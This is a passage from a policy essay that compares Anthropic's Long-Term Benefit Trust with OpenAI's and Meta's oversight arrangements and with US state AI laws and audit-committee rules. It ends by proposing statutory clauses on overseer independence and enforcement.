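OpenAI's arrangement is much weaker on financial interest. The foundation received about 26% of the corporation, worth some $130 billion at the time, so it becomes far richer if the company grows. Nearly all of the foundation's directors also sat on the corporation's board. OpenAI promised that within a year at least two would not, including the committee's chair, who may attend the corporation's board meetings as an observer. Anthropic's trustees have fewer conflicts of interest, because they are kept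 off the company's board and the Trust's share earns nothing, but they can't stop a release.

Legislators can't ask an attorney general to do the same to Anthropic. Its Trust is non-charitable and the company was never a charity, so there are no charitable assets to supervise. Anthropic would have to accept outside enforcement voluntarily, for example by naming in the trust agreement a public official or independent organisation willing to serve as an enforcer. That would answer much of the criticism about enforcement without any new law.

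Public enforcers have weaknesses too. Both attorneys general are elected politicians with many other duties, and a successor might not care about AI safety or might want the company's goodwill. Their bargaining power came from OpenAI's need for their approval to restructure, and since the restructuring they have had to rely on the threat of a lawsuit.

### Meta's Oversight Board trust

Meta's trust is the closest legal parallel to Anthropic's. Meta, then called Facebook, created it under the same Delaware statute for purpose trusts. The trust's purpose is to support independent decisions about content on online platforms, according to the Oversight Board's *Deed of Amendment* (2023). It owns a limited liability company that runs the Oversight Board.

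Money is the biggest difference between the two trusts. Facebook committed $130 million to the Oversight Board's trust in 2019, and Meta added $150 million in 2022. Meta gives up any claim to the money it transfers and can't revoke the trust. The board can therefore pay its staff during a dispute with Meta, whereas Anthropic's trustees have no known funds of their own and must ask the company for resources. But the trust agreement doesn't require Meta to keep giving, with two exceptions tied to clauses on trustees' liability and the corporate trustee's financial reports. The board is financially independent only until the money runs out, so members who want it to survive have a reason not to antagonise Meta.

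Meta chose the Oversight Board's first trustees, then picked its first co-chairs and worked with them to select other members. The trustees formally appoint members, who serve three-year terms. Under the board's charter, trustees can remove a member for breaking the code of conduct but not for a decision about content. Anthropic has described no such protection for its own trustees when they come up for renewal each year.

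The rule on amendments is also stricter. The trustees, Meta and the corporate trustee, a Delaware trust company, must all agree to any change to the agreement, and the change must be made to carry out the trust's purpose. All six trustees signed the August 2023 amendment, which widened that purpose to cover other review bodies that might arise under government regulation. Anthropic's stockholder override, by contrast, allows a large enough group of stockholders to change the Trust against the trustees' will.

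Meta doesn't need such an override because its panel has much less power than Anthropic's trustees. Meta must follow the panel's rulings on individual posts but can reject its policy advice. In January 2025 Meta ended its US fact-checking programme and loosened its rules on hateful speech without consulting the panel on either change, and the panel later criticised the company for acting hastily. The trustees' secure positions made little difference because the most important decisions were outside the panel's authority.

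A mutual veto could still work for Anthropic, since a court can already remove trustees for misconduct. But stockholders would have no quick remedy for bad judgment exercised in good faith, and trustees who choose four board members could do far more damage than a panel that reviews posts.

### What the new state AI laws require of overseers

None of the three main state laws on advanced AI requires a company to have independent people inside it, so under these laws Anthropic could abolish the Trust and continue operating as before.

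California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The framework must describe the company's internal governance and use of outside assessors, but the company decides what that governance is. Developers must report serious safety incidents to the state. They must also give employees who work on catastrophic risks an anonymous way to report concerns, and share those concerns with officers and directors at least every quarter, except anyone accused in them. The directors whom the trustees elect should therefore see these warnings, but the law gives the trustees themselves no right to see them.

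SB 53 may protect the Trust in one indirect way. If Anthropic's published framework includes a step such as consulting the trustees, the company breaks the law by skipping it. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, which is about eight minutes of revenue at the $16.8 billion Mowshowitz gives for Anthropic's third quarter of 2026. The company can also remove the step by publishing a new framework with its reasons for the change.

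New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also relies on published frameworks and incident reports, but with a shorter reporting deadline of 72 hours. State officials provide the oversight, and the Act leaves companies free to choose their directors and trustees.

Illinois's SB 315 goes furthest. The law firm Morrison Foerster's July 2026 summary, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028. An auditor can test whether a company followed its own procedures, and might report a breach that trustees had missed. But auditors have no vote, so if they find that a company is taking a foolish risk that its framework allows, somebody with authority over managers still has to act.

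A safety auditor who depends on management for next year's contract has a reason to be lenient. Sarbanes-Oxley tried to solve the same problem in financial auditing by giving the board's audit committee the power to hire and pay the auditors. A future AI law could do the same for safety auditors, and at Anthropic the trustees would be obvious candidates to choose them.

### What a company can do that legislators haven't

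No US statute gives outsiders with no money in a company the right to choose most of its board. The independent directors that US statutes require have narrower powers, such as controlling the auditor or voting on a fund's advisory contract. Even in Germany, where employees elect half of the supervisory board at the largest companies, the stockholders' side can choose the chair, who can break ties. An American legislature that tried to impose anything like the Trust on every AI company would face strong opposition and probably a constitutional challenge. Anthropic set up the Trust privately, by persuading its investors to accept the terms.

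Setting up the Trust also took only about two years, whereas independent audit committees took about sixty years to go from recommendation to law. The SEC was encouraging companies to form audit committees of independent directors as early as 1940. Stock exchanges began to require audit committees in the 1970s, and Congress made full independence mandatory in 2002. Most companies then had until October 2004 at the latest to comply, and small and foreign ones had until July 2005. AI developers may not be able to wait that long for a similar requirement.

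A private document can also be more specific than a statute. Anthropic's charter entitles trustees to notice before the company transfers a sufficiently capable model, a provision that would have meant nothing to the drafters of the 1940 or 2002 statutes. If the provision works badly, the company can revise it without waiting for Congress.

That freedom is also the main objection to private design. Anthropic wrote the rule on financial interests, chose the first trustees and hired the lawyers. The SEC received more than 185 comments on its audit committee rule, including from investor groups that argued against any exception for small fees. The public had no comparable chance to tell Anthropic that its rule should cover spouses, and couldn't read the trust agreement for three years. People who draft their own oversight can leave gaps in it without being dishonest, because they worry more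 about a reckless overseer than a timid one.

Private parties can also change the rules they write. In 2026, as Anthropic prepared to list its stock, the power to overrule the trustees seems to have passed from a broad group of stockholders to the founders and employees. A listed company, by contrast, can't exempt itself from the rule that bars audit committee members from taking consulting fees. If it tried, Nasdaq would have to delist its stock unless the company fixed the breach.

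Finally, the Trust binds only one company. Mowshowitz reads the registration statement to mean that Anthropic will accept outside evaluators working inside the company, but won't slow the development of advanced models unless its rivals do too. Trustees who forced a delay on Anthropic alone might only let a company with no trustees take the lead. Anthropic appears to accept that its own arrangements aren't enough, since one of the five goals in its *Public Benefit Report* is to make AI safety "a universal practice backstopped by law".

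### How statutory independence goes wrong

A strict definition of independence can achieve little in practice. Fund directors meet a tougher test than Anthropic's trustees and can refuse to renew the management firm's contract, yet they almost never replace the firm. In his 2002 letter to Berkshire Hathaway's shareholders, Warren Buffett complained that directors at thousands of funds had rehired the same managers year after year, however badly the managers performed. The management firm usually creates the fund and proposes its first directors, and the directors depend on it for information. Anthropic's trustees have much the same relationship with Anthropic.

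The evidence on audit committees was also discouraging when Congress acted. Roberta Romano of Yale Law School reviewed it in *The Sarbanes-Oxley Act and the Making of Quack Corporate Governance* (2005) and found that most studies showed no benefit from making the whole committee independent. Many of the companies in those studies already had a majority of independent members, so independence may still have value, but the findings are a good reason to doubt that a better definition would by itself make trustees more willing to confront managers.

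Industry can also weaken or stop a rule. In 2004 the SEC required most funds to have an independent chair and to make three-quarters of their directors independent. The US Chamber of Commerce sued, a federal court twice found fault with how the SEC had weighed the costs, and the requirement never took effect. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation, and the governor negotiated the maximum down to $1 million before the law took effect. State AI laws also face a federal threat, since President Trump ordered the Justice Department in December 2025 to set up a task force to challenge them.

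Still, these failures happened in public. Anyone could read the fund rule, the lawsuit and the court's reasons, and voters know which governor cut the fines. When Anthropic changed its Trust before the listing, outsiders learned of the change from the filing, and they still don't know what the trustees thought. Critics can also seek to amend a weak statute, but they can only ask the company to improve a private trust agreement.

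On balance, legislators should leave the Trust's powers to private design and put the definitions and enforcement into law. The power to elect a majority of the board is the most valuable innovation in Anthropic's design, but it is too new to require of every company. It has been tried once, and the directors elected by the trustees held a working majority for 38 days. The law should define a financial interest because regulators have refined such definitions for decades and a company gains little legitimate advantage from writing its own.

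A modest law could apply only to companies that tell investors or the public that independent people oversee them. Such a company would have to meet the statutory definition or stop making the claim. Some would stop, which would at least be informative. If a company kept the claim, investors and employees could check it against the definition instead of relying on the company's own description.

### Clauses for a drafter

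Six features of the Trust are worth copying:

- **Votes without money.** The overseers' stock elects directors and has no claim on profits.
- **A fixed majority.** The charter reserves most board seats for the overseers' choices, so that a larger board can't dilute them.
- **A ban on equity.** This is stricter than the audit committee rule and suits people who must weigh other interests against stockholders' returns.
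- **Self-selection.** Neither investors nor executives get a vote on new overseers, though a statute should require the overseers to publish any objection the company makes.
- **Access to information.** Overseers can request whatever their purpose reasonably requires, and the company may refuse only on listed grounds.
- **Notice of model transfers.** The period should be long enough to fill an empty board seat, which five days is not.

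A statute would have to supply the rest:

- **Who counts as an overseer.** The definition should turn on what people do, as it does for fund directors, so that a new title doesn't put them outside the law.
- **What counts as an interest.** It should include notes, a spouse's pay and shares, large holdings in the company's main backers, and big gifts to an overseer's employer from the company or any fund it controls. It should exempt index funds and the overseers' own voting share.
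- **No other fees.** Overseers may take pay for overseeing and nothing else, as on an audit committee.
- **A wait before changing sides.** The one-year rule for auditors is a ready model, and it should also require overseers to step back as soon as job talks begin.
- **A budget the overseers set.** Under section 301 of Sarbanes-Oxley, the audit committee hires its own advisers and decides what funding is appropriate, and the company has to pay.
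- **Security in office.** Overseers should serve terms of several years, and nobody should be able to remove them for a decision made in good faith. Meta's panel already has the second protection.
- **A deadline for vacancies.** Nasdaq generally gives companies no more than a year to fill a gap on the audit committee.
- **A public enforcer.** An attorney general or the SEC should be able to sue both the overseers and the company, because the private parties who can sue now may prefer passive overseers.
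- **Limits on any override.** If stockholders can overrule the overseers, they should have to give public notice and wait at least 30 days while the overseers publish a reply. Executives' votes, including those of any company they control, shouldn't count.

The last clause would be the hardest for Anthropic to accept because, without the founders' votes, employees could no longer join them in overruling the Trust. It would also return the power to override the Trust to investors, who have their own reasons to want compliant trustees. A drafter who trusts neither group could drop the override and let a court remove overseers for proven neglect of their purpose.
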